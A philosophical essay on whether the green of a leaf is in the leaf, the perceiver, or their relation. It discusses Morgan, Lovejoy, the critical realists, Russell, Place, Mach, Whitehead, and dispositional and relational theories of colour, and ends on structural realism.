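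Morgan called the first "advenience". Light leaves the lampshade and reaches the retina, where it causes a chemical change. He compared this change to the record on a photographic plate, and added that it happens only inside the person.

"Intervenience" covers everything that then happens in the organism. In Morgan's account, an upside-down image forms in each eye, and the two images differ slightly. The eyes turn towards each other and the lenses focus. The brain revives traces of earlier handling, and perhaps of smells and tastes. These events end in behaviour towards the lampshade, such as reaching for it.

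In the last stage, which Morgan called "projicience", a word he borrowed from Sherrington, the mind refers the result of these events to a thing at a distance, so that the person sees a green lampshade over there. Morgan explained this by natural selection. The retina is in contact only with the light that reaches it, but an animal has to deal with whatever the light came from. Animals whose minds referred colours and shapes to roughly the right places behaved more successfully and survived.

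A person may still locate a colour somewhere other than where the light came from. *Lecture VIII. Vision and Contact*, the part of Morgan's book that deals with colour, gives an example from his bedroom. He woke, looked at a sunlit window and quickly shut his eyes. A violet-purple shape with a round top and a dark bar across it appeared at the window's distance and jerked about as his eyes moved. After a while it turned a dirty green. The colours seemed to be in the room, but the changes that produced them were in his eyes and brain.

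Morgan granted that people act as if colours belong to things and would go badly wrong otherwise. Someone who attributed the red of a berry to their own cortex would not know where to reach. But an animal would need to attribute colours to things whether they arose in the things, in the animal or in both. The success of the practice is therefore no evidence that colours are in things. This seems right, and it weakens Alexander's case, which relied on our directly apprehending the colour as being in the ruby. Alexander also held that the ruby's redness is what acts on the eye. Morgan asked what grounds there were for saying so, since physiologists needed only the light to explain the effect on the eye.

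James had objected to theories on which sensations start inside the body and then move outwards. Projicience involves no such movement, because Morgan regarded a colour as a sign, and a sign can refer to a thing without travelling to it, as the word "red" does when applied to a ruby. He made the same point against the mathematician and philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who complained that theories of this kind split nature into colourless causes and "psychic additions" that the mind throws over them. Morgan answered that mind and body are two attributes of one nature, a view he took from Spinoza, so the mind adds nothing to nature from outside. This answers the charge that the mind adds something to nature, but not the whole complaint, because Morgan's world still has no colours when nobody is looking and is then only what he called a "skeleton world of physical events".

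Morgan wrote that colour "lives in the whole situation" of person and thing, and that there is no colour if either is absent. But the mechanism he described places colour more firmly in the organism than this summary does. He put the sign inside the person, and held that it occurs whenever the right events take place in the visual centre of the cortex, whatever causes them. If so, the green can occur without the lampshade, and his after-image of the window is an example of colour occurring in this way.

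Morgan also rejected the view, held by Moore and Alexander, that awareness is the same whatever its object. He thought that seeing red differs from seeing green as much as red differs from green. If all the difference is in the object, the organism contributes only a uniform awareness, and the green has to come from outside it.

### Why shape is different

Morgan believed that a quartz crystal has its shape whether or not anyone perceives it. His reason was that we can measure shape by contact. When the ends of a pair of calipers touch two points on the crystal, they are the same distance apart as the points. A person can transfer a length in this way from hand to ruler and from ruler to wall. We can't measure this way by sight, because the image behind the lens always differs in size from the object. Morgan admitted that touch, too, gives only appearances, and that anyone who goes on to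 say what the crystal is like in itself takes a "fatal leap", but he chose to take it.

One can also compare colours by contact, for instance by laying a paint sample against a leaf. But the sample and the leaf may be metamers, which match in colour but may stop matching when the observer or the light changes, whereas two rods that match in length will match for any observer and in any light. The contrast between shape and colour therefore has more support than Morgan's appeal to touch alone gives it.

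Morgan ended the lecture with a guess about the events in the organism. He supposed two reversible chemical processes, α and β, each of which can run in a positive or a negative direction. He labelled the lights of the spectrum d to j, from the slowest vibration to the fastest. Each cell below gives the colour that goes with a combination of the two processes and, in brackets, the light that sets them going:

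| | β positive | β at rest | β negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| α positive | purple (d and j together) | red (d) | orange-yellow (e) |
| α at rest | violet (j) | – | yellow-green (f) |
| α negative | blue (i) | blue-green (h) | green (g) |

On this view, colour corresponds to the state of the organism, and different lights can produce the same state. Lights f and h together produce α– and β–, so the mixture looks the same green as g alone. Purple needs light from both ends of the spectrum. If we assume that the two directions of a process cancel, the scheme also yields the complementary pairs that Helmholtz listed. Red cancels blue-green in α, yellow-green cancels violet in β, and orange-yellow cancels blue in both, so each pair produces white.

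Holt's frequency theory could not explain these mixtures. Morgan called his scheme provisional, and its chemistry was wrong, but any theory that ties colour to the organism's state can explain metamers in the same way. No such scheme explains why α– β– should go with green and α+ β+ with purple, when the reverse would work as well. Holt made this complaint against Münsterberg.

### Lovejoy's reply to the new realists

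Lovejoy attacked the new realists in articles from 1911 onwards and at length in *The Revolt Against Dualism* (1930). He relied on a principle of identity. If what is immediately present to an observer's mind is the outer object itself, whatever is true of one is true of the other. So if they differ in time, place or character, they are two separate things.

Lovejoy thought that the image and the object differ in time, place and quality. Drake had cited an extinct star, which is seen after it has ceased to exist. Light from a leaf three metres away takes about ten billionths of a second to reach the eye, and the eye and brain take perhaps another tenth of a second, so the image is always later than the state of the leaf that caused it. An image in a mirror appears behind the glass while the object stands in front. A leaf may look grey at dusk to one observer and green to another who has a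 lamp. Holt had answered such cases by pointing to cameras, which also record late and in the wrong place. Lovejoy could accept the comparison, because a photograph of a star is a separate object from the star.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021) traces arguments of this form to David Hume, who argued in 1748 that the table we see shrinks as we walk away, while the real table does not, so what we see must be an image in the mind. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid replied that there is no contradiction if the shrinking is only how the real table appears, because a thing's appearances can vary while the thing stays the same. Moore later considered a similar view, on which a person looking at a tilted coin is aware of part of the coin's own surface, which only appears to change shape.

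On this reply, a leaf can look grey at dusk without anything grey being present. The star case is harder, but one could still say that the seeing happens tonight and reveals the star as it was. Lovejoy would answer that something bright is present to the observer tonight, and that it cannot be a star that no longer exists. The dispute therefore depends on whether an appearance is itself a thing, with a date, a place and a colour.

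The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave a reason for thinking that the green is in the organism in *Scientific Thought* (1923). He held that when a thing appears to have some sensible quality, the observer is directly aware of a "sensum", which really has that quality and is closely related to the thing. His example was a penny that looks elliptical from the side. He argued that if nothing elliptical were before the mind, it would be hard to understand why the penny looks elliptical and not some other shape. By the same reasoning, a person to whom a leaf looks green is aware of a green sensum, whether or not the leaf is green.

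Broad's theory gives the quality a bearer, but does not clearly put that bearer in the organism. He did not think that sensa are states of mind, though he accepted that events in the observer's body help to determine which sensa the observer is aware of. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most early advocates of sense data, as sensa are more usually called, took them to exist apart from the mind. Most philosophers came to regard them as mental only later.

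Broad's argument is weakest in its step from "looks" to "is". A coat can look expensive without anything expensive being before the mind. Broad limited the step to qualities such as colour and shape, where it is more tempting, but he needed to explain why it is valid for those qualities if it fails for others. Few philosophers now accept the sense-datum theory. *A Theory of Sense-Data* cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents accepted it and 5% leaned towards it.

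### The critical realists

In *Essays in Critical Realism*, Drake, Lovejoy and five other American philosophers (1920) proposed a different account of what is present to the mind. They wanted to maintain the independence of outer things without treating them as parts of experience. Sellars, one of the seven, had already argued in *Critical Realism* (1916) that perception involves a subject, an idea and a physical thing, whereas the new realists recognised only the subject and the thing.

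The 1920 volume placed the "datum" between the outer object and the state of mind. Bode, an American philosopher sympathetic to pragmatism, explains in his review *Critical Realism* (1922) that the datum is an "essence", the whole character of what appears, considered apart from whether anything with that character exists. Strong reported that he had struggled for years to describe this middle item, and kept turning it into one or the other, until he heard Santayana explain the idea of essence. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Critical Realism*, Santayana held that an essence is a universal, which is the same whether it characterises one thing, many or none. The green that someone sees could therefore be the character of a thousand leaves or of nothing, and it cannot be a part of any one leaf.

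The critical realists held that when the organism enters a certain state, a green shape appears, and the observer at once takes it to be the character of an outer thing, such as a leaf. They denied that the observer first inspects a mental picture and then infers the leaf. In their view, the green shape is the datum by means of which the observer knows the leaf itself.

The critical realists disagreed about where the datum gets its character, but discussed this only in two footnotes. Lovejoy, Pratt and Sellars held that the datum is always the character of an existing mental state. On their view, when someone sees green, that person's mental state has the quality green. Drake, Rogers, Santayana and Strong held that the datum also depends on what the mental state does, and that no existing thing need have the character that appears.

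Bode quotes an example from the volume in support of the second view. A person may see a blue cushion through tinted glasses, or in light so faint that the cushion looks nearly black, and still perceive it as a blue cushion. The mental state need not contain any blue. The blue comes from association and from the organism's readiness to act as it would towards something blue. The example is persuasive about what the person takes the cushion to be, but less so about how it looks. People in a dim room can usually tell that a cushion looks almost black while knowing that it is blue.

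Strong had a better example in the perception of distance. When we look at something near, our eyes turn inwards and their lenses focus, and the muscles produce faint sensations. These sensations make the thing look near, although nothing in them resembles nearness. So a mental state can present a character that it does not have. Strong could identify the sensations that do this for distance, but neither he nor Drake identified a sensation that is not green and makes a leaf look green in full daylight.

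If Lovejoy, Pratt and Sellars were right in this disagreement, the green is a quality of something in the perceiver. If Santayana was right, the green is a universal, which has no location, and only the state that brings it to mind is in the organism.

Bode raised an objection that applies to both sides. He argued that someone who turns their attention from the blue cushion to the sensation of blue simply finds blue again, along with such things as a feeling of strain in the eyes. The blue has a new context, but nothing in it has become mental. Strong argued that mental states must exist, since otherwise nothing would explain why a datum is given at one time and not at another. Bode replied that this is an inference, and that the critical realists had criticised older theories for reaching outer things by inference. Frank Thilly was harsher. In *Contemporary American Philosophy* (1926), he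 described the mental state that carries the data as a ghost of the old soul.

Strong seems right to infer that something in the perceiver must change when a leaf comes into view. But it does not follow that whatever changes is green, and Bode was right that introspection does not show that it is.

### Russell's physiologist

Bertrand Russell identified the green that a person sees with an event in that person's brain. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he started from the causes of perception. A chain of events leads from the leaf through the light, the eye and the optic nerve to the brain. Each event is close to the one before it, and at the end comes the percept, Russell's term for what occurs when someone sees a patch of green. He thought it would be very strange if this last effect sprang back to the leaf, like a stretched rope that snaps, so he concluded that the percept must be inside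 the head, where the chain ends.

The obvious difficulty for this view is that the green looks as if it were outside the head. Russell answered by distinguishing the head a person perceives from their physical head. A person looking at a leaf can usually see the side of their own nose, and the green patch appears some way in front of it. But the nose as seen is also a percept. The distance between the two is within the person's visual field, and the whole field is in the physical brain. Similarly, a map in a drawer in Oxford shows Paris a long way from Oxford, though both marks are in the drawer.

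Russell then applied the argument to a physiologist who examines someone else's brain. Light from the exposed brain enters the physiologist's eye and causes a percept, which is in the physiologist's own head. Russell concluded that what the physiologist sees is part of the physiologist's own brain, not the brain being examined.

Russell's conclusion sounds absurd because "what the physiologist sees" normally means the object the physiologist is looking at. In that sense the physiologist sees the patient's brain, and may learn by looking where a tumour is. But Russell meant the percept. His point, stated without the paradox, is that the grey that appears to the physiologist is a quality of an event in the physiologist's own head.

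Even so, the causal chain shows only where the last effect is. Moore would have agreed that the act of seeing occurs in the observer but denied that the green does, since he held that the two are distinct. Russell once drew the same distinction, but he gave it up in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) and from then on regarded the patch of green and the seeing of it as one event. The location of the seeing settles the location of the green only on that assumption.

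### Nothing green in an opened brain

The main objection to putting the green in the nervous system is that nobody finds it there. A surgeon who opens the skull of a patient looking at a leaf sees pinkish-grey tissue and blood, and finds nothing green by cutting further.

Russell's account of the physiologist contains an answer. The surgeon sees the tissue by reflected light, which carries information only about how the tissue affects light. If an event in the patient's cortex has the quality green, the light could not carry that quality to the surgeon's eye. Russell held that physics describes how events are arranged and what they cause, but not what they are like in themselves. The grey that the surgeon sees is likewise a quality of the surgeon's own percept and does not show what the patient's brain events are like.

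Suppose the patient is awake and can see a leaf beside a mirror that shows the patient's exposed visual cortex. The patient sees green in one part of the visual field and grey in another. On Russell's view, both colours are qualities of events in that cortex. The grey occurs because light from the cortex has reached the patient's eyes, and the green occurs because light from the leaf has. The patient should therefore expect to see grey tissue in the mirror even if the green is in the brain.

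This reply answers the objection but gives no evidence that the green is in the brain. It claims that the qualities of brain events can't be observed from outside, and anyone could defend an undetectable green in the leaf in the same way. Russell's positive reason for placing the green in the brain is still the argument from causes, which assumes that the green and the seeing of it are one event.

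Wilfrid Sellars, the son of the critical realist, raised another difficulty for this answer in the 1960s. A patch of green can look perfectly even, with no gaps or parts of another kind, but the activity of the cortex consists of impulses in many separate cells. If the patch is that activity, it must have a complicated structure where none appears. Russell could reply that a percept may have more structure than the perceiver notices, just as a distant crowd looks like a single dark mass. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the green is not altogether as it seems to the person who sees it.

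The British psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place answered the objection in "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?" (1956). He argued that it rests on the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that someone who describes how things look is describing objects on a kind of screen inside the head. Place accused Sherrington, among others, of this mistake. He said that a person who reports a green after-image is having the sort of experience people normally have when they look at a green patch of light, and is not reporting any green thing. If the experience is a brain process, the surgeon should no more expect it to be green than expect the thought of an elephant to be large.

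Parts of this answer are much older than brain science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes did not think the mind becomes red when it has an idea of red, or square when it has an idea of a square. The idea represents the quality without having it. Berkeley said that colours exist in the mind only as it perceives them, and that this does not make the mind red or blue. Strong's example of distance rests on the same principle. Place's contribution was to apply it to the claim that experiences are processes in the brain.

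Place's answer is simpler than Russell's, and it removes the reason for expecting to find anything green in the skull, because it gives up the claim that the green is there. Place thought that we first learn colour words for things around us, such as grass and leaves, and only later use them to describe experiences. His theory puts the experience of green in the brain but allows the green itself to be a property of the leaf, whereas Russell located both in the brain.

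After-images are the hardest case for Place. Morgan's violet-purple window and the green one that followed it were plainly different, although his eyes were shut and nothing of either colour was in front of him. Place could say that each experience was of the kind that things of that colour usually cause, but Morgan could tell the two apart without thinking about causes, so the experiences must have differed in themselves. Place can say that this was a difference between brain processes, which Morgan could notice but not describe. Russell would say that Morgan noticed the colours themselves, which were qualities of events in his brain. Seeing that the brain tissue is grey does not decide between the two accounts, because both predict it.

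## The view that green depends on leaf and organism together

Nunn and Holt located the green in the leaf, while Russell located it in the brain. Before any of them wrote on the subject, the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had proposed that the same green can count as physical or mental, depending on which of its relations someone is studying.

### Mach's tree

Mach, in *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), started from colours, sounds, pressures, spaces and times, which he called "elements". A body, in his view, is a fairly stable group of elements. His writing table remained the same table in bright and dim light, and would have remained the same if a leg had been repaired, because most of the group persisted. The self is another such group, made up of memories, moods and feelings attached to one particular body. He thought nothing would be left of a table or a self without its elements, so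 he saw no need for an unknowable thing behind the colours.

On this view, a colour is a physical object when someone studies how it depends on the light source, and a sensation when someone studies how it depends on the retina. Mach's example was a white ball, which turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp and red in front of a lithium lamp. Someone who changes the lamps and notes the results is doing physics. The ball also turns yellow if the observer takes the drug santonin, and disappears if the observer closes their eyes. Someone who studies these changes is doing physiology or psychology. The two investigations differ in direction but have the same subject matter.

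Mach's *Some Questions of Psycho-Physics* (1891), published in *The Monist*, applied this view to a green leaf. Paul Carus, the journal's editor, had written that feeling and motion are as inseparable as the two sides of a sheet of paper. Mach had published much the same view in 1863 but had given it up, because the comparison still counts two things where he now saw only one. He described seeing a tree with green leaves (A) and a hard (B), grey (C) trunk. He called A, B and C elements rather than sensations or motions, because he wanted to describe the tree before adopting any theory about it. He held that an ordinary person who takes the greenness to be part of the world is right, from that person's point of view. If Mach shut his eye (K) and took away his hand (L), A, B and C would disappear. Considered in their dependence on K and L, they are his sensations, though the green is still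 the same A.

It follows that nobody has to explain how a feeling of green arises from a physical green, because they are the same thing. Mach also refused to give the vibrations of light the same standing as the green. He regarded vibrations and atoms as aids to thought that physicists use to connect their observations and may later discard, and he complained that physicists had taught people to think the motions of atoms "more real" than the green of trees. Strong evidence that atoms exist emerged within twenty years, which counts against this part of his view. But one can accept atoms and still agree that the green is related to both the lamp and the eye.

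The four-band example used earlier to explain metamers supports his claim about dependence. Doubling the light in the fourth band raised the L response to surface A from 2.3 to 2.5. Doubling the surface's reflectance or the cone's weight in that band instead has the same effect. The 2.5 can't be divided into shares for the lamp, the leaf and the eye, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into shares for its width and height. But 2.5 is a cone's response, not a colour, so the example shows only that the causes of seeing green act jointly. A philosopher who puts the green wholly in the brain can accept that.

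Mach had a separate argument against placing colour in the head. He had once heard people seriously discuss how the perception of a large tree could fit inside a person's little head. He replied that his sensations are not in his head, because his head and the tree lie in the same field. Lying on a sofa with his right eye shut, he saw his body and the room framed by his eyebrow, nose and moustache. Russell later began from the same observation but placed the whole field inside a physical head that nobody sees. Mach's account included no such second head, so he could not draw Russell's conclusion.

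Mach's account of memory is less complete. The green of a remembered tree is paler and more fleeting than the green of a seen one, and it appears in what he called a different domain. He explained this as a difference in the other elements the green is joined to. In his 1891 article he used separate letters for remembered and imagined things, and admitted that he did not know exactly how they differ from A, B and C.

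### One room in two histories

William James reached a similar view in his essay "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?" (1904). He argued that "consciousness" is not the name of a special stuff, and used the room his reader is sitting in as an example. The room as seen is a single piece of experience that belongs both to the reader's life and to the history of the house. James compared it to the single point where two lines cross, which is on both lines.

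The same piece of experience behaves differently in the two histories. As a room, it may have existed for thirty years, and destroying it would take an earthquake or a gang of workmen. As the reader's state of mind, it may have begun a moment ago, and the reader can end it by closing their eyes. An imagined fire would not burn the room down, as a real one would. This test of whether something is physical or mental is clearer than Mach's because it depends on how the thing acts on the other members of its group. The green of a leaf likewise belongs both to the history of a tree, where it fades in autumn, and to the life of someone who glances up at it.

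Lovejoy's principle of identity, that whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any description, seems to conflict with James's view, since nothing can be both thirty years old and a moment old. James can answer that the ages belong to the histories in which the thing appears, just as one station can be the first stop on one railway line and the tenth on another. This answer works less well when the observer closes their eyes. If that destroys the green, the tree loses it too. If it only removes the green from the observer's history, the green stays on the tree with nobody looking, as the new realists believed. James must also say which colour belongs to the tree's history when the leaf looks different to a colour-blind neighbour. If both colours do, the leaf has many colours, like Nunn's buttercup.

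### Lenin's objection

Several Russian Marxists admired Mach, and one of them, Alexander Bogdanov, adopted his idea that the elements are neutral between the physical and the mental. In *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909), Lenin tried to show that no Marxist could hold this view. He argued that Mach had to choose between idealism and materialism. If the elements are sensations, nothing can exist independently of nerves and minds, and Mach is an idealist like Berkeley, using new terms. If physical objects exist independently of the nerves and cause sensations by acting on the retina, Mach has become a materialist. If "element" means neither, Lenin said, the word is "an empty bauble".

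Some of what Mach wrote supports the first reading. He wrote that it is correct to say the world consists only of our sensations, and he often added "complexes of sensations" in brackets after "complexes of elements". He also warned readers that he used the word "sensation" because it was familiar, and that elements are sensations only insofar as they depend on the body. Lenin quoted this warning and thought it was a trick.

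A defender can reply that "sensation" and "physical object" describe relations, as "daughter" and "employer" do. A woman can be both a daughter and an employer, and it makes no sense to ask which she really is. In the same way, calling an element a sensation in one relation does not make it only a sensation. The defender can also point to green and hardness as examples of elements, which seems to me a fair answer to the charge that the word "element" has no meaning.

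This view does not settle whether a leaf that nobody sees is green. In a passage from his book on mechanics (1883), which Lenin quoted, Mach wrote that heat's connection with a flame and its connection with the nerves never exist separately, and that an investigator can neglect one of them only for a time. A defender could say that an unseen leaf is green without any nerves, and so join the new realists. Or the defender could say that the leaf has no green while unseen, but that green would appear if there were light and a suitable eye. The second answer keeps the green dependent on both leaf and organism, and it is close to the view of colour as a disposition that many philosophers defended later in the twentieth century.

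Lenin held that light waves of a definite length exist outside us and produce the sensation of a particular colour when they act on the retina. Helmholtz's mixtures show that this is too simple, though Lenin could have allowed for them without changing his philosophy. On his account, green also depends on the organism as much as on the light. Mach agreed about that dependence, but he and Lenin disagreed over whether matter comes before sensation or both are ways of grouping something else.

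### Whitehead's protest

Whitehead complained in *The Concept of Nature* (1920) that scientists and philosophers had divided nature in two. On their theory, molecules and electrons act on the mind, which then produces the nature people are aware of, including the greenness of trees, the song of birds and the warmth of the sun. Whitehead objected that this makes the molecules and electrons a conjecture and the nature people perceive a dream. He wanted the red glow of a sunset to be as much a part of nature as the waves that explain it, and he thought science should study how the two are connected without asking what the mind has added.

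Morgan replied that the mind is part of nature and so adds nothing from outside, but he did not address what Whitehead put in place of the division. Whitehead held that a colour enters nature through a relation with several terms. In his example of a blue coat seen in a mirror, the terms include the state of the observer's body, the place behind the mirror where the blue appears, the coat, the mirror and the lighting in the room. "The coat is blue" is therefore shorthand for a statement relating all of these terms.

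Whitehead's account handles mirrors better than Holt's. It allows blue to be located behind the mirror for an observer in front of it without being there as a brick would be. But it does little to explain how an unseen leaf can be green. If one of the terms is the state of an observer's body, a leaf in an empty forest lacks that term, and its green seems to be missing from nature, just as it is from Morgan's "skeleton world".

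### A power to look green

Locke called a colour a power in the object. In the usual modern version of his view, a thing is green if and only if it is disposed to look green to normal perceivers in normal conditions. An object can have a disposition without displaying it. Sugar is soluble even in the packet, and a leaf can be green at midnight because of how it would look by day. If "normal perceivers" means people as they are now, then leaves were green before there were people to see them.

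Colin McGinn defended such an account in *The Subjective View* (1983) and accepted that it makes colour relative. If things that look red to us look green to Martians, those things are red for us and green for the Martians, and neither group is mistaken.

The condition is hard to apply because it is not obvious which light is normal. Surfaces A and C matched in even light but not when the light in one band doubled. Mark Johnston described a different difficulty in "How to Speak of the Colors" (1992). He imagined a green chameleon sitting in the dark that instantly turns red when it senses that someone is about to switch on the light. The chameleon is green in the dark, but it would not look green to anyone who looked. A defender can answer that the disposition belongs to the skin as it is in the dark. That skin would look green if it stayed the same, just as a vase is still fragile when someone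 stands ready to catch it.

Dispositions are also poor explanations. Saying that a leaf looks green because it has a disposition to look green is like the claim by the doctor in Molière's play that opium makes people sleepy because it has a power to do so. The leaf's pigments and cell walls explain why it looks green. Someone who wants the green itself to be a cause therefore has a reason to identify it with the physical basis of the disposition, and to define it without reference to the organism.

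### Whether the account is circular

"Green" appears on both sides of the condition. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman argued in "Colour as a Secondary Quality" (1989) that this is a serious fault if experience represents things as having the property that the condition defines. For a leaf to look green is for it to look as if it has a certain property. If that property is a disposition to look green, then for the leaf to look green is for it to look as if it is disposed to look green, and one can repeat the substitution without end.

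A statement can have the same term on both sides and still be informative. The equation x = 12 – x has the unknown on both sides, yet it fixes x as 6. But "green is the disposition to look green" stays true if "red" replaces "green" in both places, so it is more like x = x. Taken alone, it does not distinguish green things from red ones.

Some defenders say that the condition is meant for people who already know how green things look. Its purpose is to explain what it is for a leaf to be green, not to teach anyone the word "green". This is a reasonable aim, but it does not stop the substitutions, because the leaf must still be disposed to look some definite way.

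Christopher Peacocke, in "Colour Concepts and Colour Experience" (1984), avoided the circularity by using two properties. When someone sees a green leaf, part of their visual field has a property that he wrote as green′ ("green-prime"), which belongs to the experience. A leaf is green if it is disposed to produce experiences in which the relevant part of the field is green′. This is not circular because the definition of green′ does not mention green. But green′ is much like the quality that Broad attributed to his sensa. It depends on the perceiver, and the leaf has only a power to produce it.

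Another solution is to identify the experience by example, as the kind that grass and emeralds usually cause in people, which is close to what Place did. This requires no special property of the visual field, but it does not explain what makes experiences of that kind alike.

Either repair answers the charge of circularity, but both take the quality of the experience as given and use it to explain what it is for the leaf to be green. A dispositional account of this sort may be right about the leaf without explaining why seeing green has the quality it does.

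### Green for someone, somewhere

Jonathan Cohen's *The Red and the Real* (2009) gives the fullest defence of colour relationalism, the view that a colour is a relation between an object, a kind of perceiver and viewing conditions. His main argument starts from the fact that two people who both pass the usual tests of colour vision may see the same paint chip differently in the same light. One may see a pure green and the other a slightly bluish green. Cohen sees no reason, apart from prejudice, to say that only one of them is right about the chip's colour. He concludes that both are right, and that the chip is pure green for the first and bluish green for the second.

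"The chip is pure green" and "the chip is not pure green" contradict each other. If pure green is a relation between an object, a perceiver and the lighting, the statements become "the chip is pure green for Ann in this light" and "the chip is not pure green for Ben in this light", which can both be true. Nunn also accepted all of a thing's apparent colours, but he put them in the thing alone, so he had difficulty with qualities that the perceiver's body helps to produce. Cohen avoids this difficulty because he makes the perceiver part of what the colour is.

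Cohen explained the relation in terms of what a colour does. To be green for a perceiver in certain conditions is to have the property that disposes a thing to look green to that perceiver in those conditions. The perceiver could be a bee, or perhaps a machine with unfamiliar sensors. In ordinary talk, nobody mentions the perceiver or the conditions, because speakers assume people like themselves and something like daylight. The account also allows for mistakes. A person who calls a navy coat black by candlelight is right about its colour for them in that light, but wrong if they mean its colour for ordinary people by day.

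Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, who identify colours with kinds of reflectance, argue that when nobody can tell who is right about a colour, it doesn't follow that both are right. If two thermometers differ by a tenth of a degree and there is no third to check them against, we conclude that at least one is slightly wrong, not that the water has two temperatures. They say there may be facts about colour that nobody can know.

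Cohen can point out that physicists know what temperature is independently of any particular thermometer, so they know what makes one accurate. There is no agreed standard for pure green independent of how things look to people. I think this makes the comparison with thermometers weaker than it first seems, but it does not make both observers right. Whether such a standard exists, agreed or not, depends on how far the physical properties of surfaces determine their colours.

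### Colours do not look like relations

A leaf's green looks like a feature of its surface alone, not something that involves the observer. Boghossian and Velleman pointed out that when someone switches on the light in a dark room, the colours of the furniture look as if the light had revealed them. If colours looked like dispositions, they should look as if the light had activated them. McGinn came to find this kind of objection convincing, and in "Another Look at Color" (1996) he gave up the dispositional view he had defended earlier.

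But a property can be relational without seeming so. A one-kilogram stone feels heavy, and the heaviness seems to belong to the stone. Its weight is a force between the stone and the body it rests on, about 9.8 newtons on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. Paying closer attention to how the stone feels would not reveal this. Cohen argues similarly that experience may present a relation without presenting it as one. It is also unclear whether vision presents colours as non-relational or merely doesn't present them as relational.

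An opponent may answer that colours are a special case, because we learn everything about a colour's nature by seeing it. Johnston named this claim "Revelation", and quoted Russell, who wrote that a person who sees a colour knows it perfectly and completely. If Revelation is true, a colour cannot be a relation that nobody noticed. Nor can it be a kind of reflectance or an event in the brain, since neither is apparent to someone looking at a leaf. Revelation is therefore compatible with few of the positions in the dispute. Without it, the way colours look is only weak evidence against relationalism.

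### Chirimuuta's perceptual interactions

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who has also worked in vision science, proposed in *Outside Color* (2015) that colours are properties of perceptual interactions. Such an interaction requires a perceiver whose visual system can tell spectral differences apart and a stimulus with differences that this system can use. On this view, greenness characterises the process in which a person sees the leaf, much as speed characterises a run, and neither the leaf nor the brain is green.

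Chirimuuta calls the view "colour adverbialism" because it treats colour words as describing how someone sees, so that a person sees the leaf "greenly". Older adverbial theories applied this to everything in experience, including shapes. In a well-known 1975 objection, Frank Jackson argued that these theories could not distinguish seeing a green square and a red circle from seeing a red square and a green circle, since both would be seeing greenly, redly, squarely and circularly. Chirimuuta's view can avoid this objection because it applies only to colour. The square and the circle are things in front of the observer, and someone looking at a green square and a red circle sees the square greenly and the circle redly.

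Chirimuuta draws much of her support from research on what colour vision is for. She argues that the visual system uses spectral differences to see the shapes and materials of things, whereas the older view was that it works out the shapes first and then fills in the colour. For example, a change in brightness across a wall may be the edge of a shadow or of a patch of paint. If the hue changes sharply at the same line, it is more likely to be paint. This is good evidence that colour vision is a way of finding out about things. It does not show that colours belong to the process, because touch is also a way of finding out about things, and the hardness people discover by pressing a table belongs to the table.

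Her view explains why nobody finds green by opening a brain, and it does not require a leaf to have a different colour for every passer-by. But it conflicts with the ordinary belief that leaves are green while nobody is looking, unless "green" then means only that they can take part in such an interaction, which amounts to the disposition that Locke's successors describe. A dream of a green leaf is even harder for her view to explain, because the sleeper's eyes are shut and there is no stimulus to interact with.

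## Structure and quality

People can disagree about where the green of a leaf is and still agree that turquoise looks both greenish and bluish, and that nothing looks both greenish and reddish. Facts like these concern the structure of colours. During the 1920s several philosophers and scientists came to believe that science can describe only structure, and some of them extended this claim to language in general. If the claim about language is right, the question of where the quality of green is concerns something that nobody can describe.

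### When two systems share a structure

Two hues are neighbours if some colour looks like both of them. Red and yellow are neighbours because of orange, yellow and green because of lime, green and blue because of turquoise, and blue and red because of purple. Red and green are not neighbours, and neither are yellow and blue. Linking each of the four hues to its neighbours therefore forms a closed ring.

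In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman described a small society with the same arrangement. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. If we pair red with A, yellow with B, green with C and blue with D, two hues are neighbours exactly when the people paired with them know each other.

Two systems share a structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system stand in its ordering relation if and only if their partners stand in the other system's ordering relation. Neither the members nor the relations need to be alike, so a set of people related by who knows whom could share a structure with a set of colours related by similarity.

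More than one pairing can preserve the relation. Of the 24 ways to pair four hues with four people, eight do, including one that exchanges red and green. So the ring alone does not show which dot is green.

Some systems do not share the structure of the ring. Arranging the hues by the wavelength of the light that usually produces them gives a row: blue, green, yellow, red. A row of four has three pairs of neighbours and a ring of four has four, so no way of pairing their members preserves all the neighbours. The row lacks the pair of red and blue, whose wavelengths are the furthest apart, even though purple looks like both.

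### The claim that science describes only structure

The idea that we can know the order of things without knowing their qualities owes a good deal to Helmholtz's view of sensations as signs. Helmholtz thought that regular changes in these signs reflect regularities among their causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick* explains.

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell made this into a theory of what we can know about unperceived things. He assumed that if a person sees two colours at once, two physically different stimuli have reached the eye. A physicist can use assumptions of this kind to work out how the stimuli are ordered. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture. Russell recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties, in a passage quoted in Landini's *Well-Ordering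 in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018). In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman class the theory as a version of Locke's view that we know outer things through inner representations of them.

Russell's assumption holds in only one direction, because metamers are different stimuli that produce the same colour. The stimuli are therefore more varied than the colours. The London Underground, which Newman used to explain what it means for matter to consist of atoms, is a good model of this looser match. The network map shows a whole station as a dot, while a plan of the station shows every passage. A colour corresponds to a family of reflectances much as the dot corresponds to all those passages.

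The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar conclusion by considering how physicists work. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he discussed an exam question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. A student replaces the elephant with a mass of two tons, which is a reading on a weighing machine, and replaces the hill with an angle and the turf with a coefficient of friction. The student then calculates another reading without needing to know what an elephant is. A physicist who measures a leaf's reflectance likewise ends up with a number for each wavelength. Eddington thought that the things behind such readings have a nature that physics does not describe. He believed that each of us knows this nature in one case, because our own consciousness is what lies behind any readings taken from our brains.

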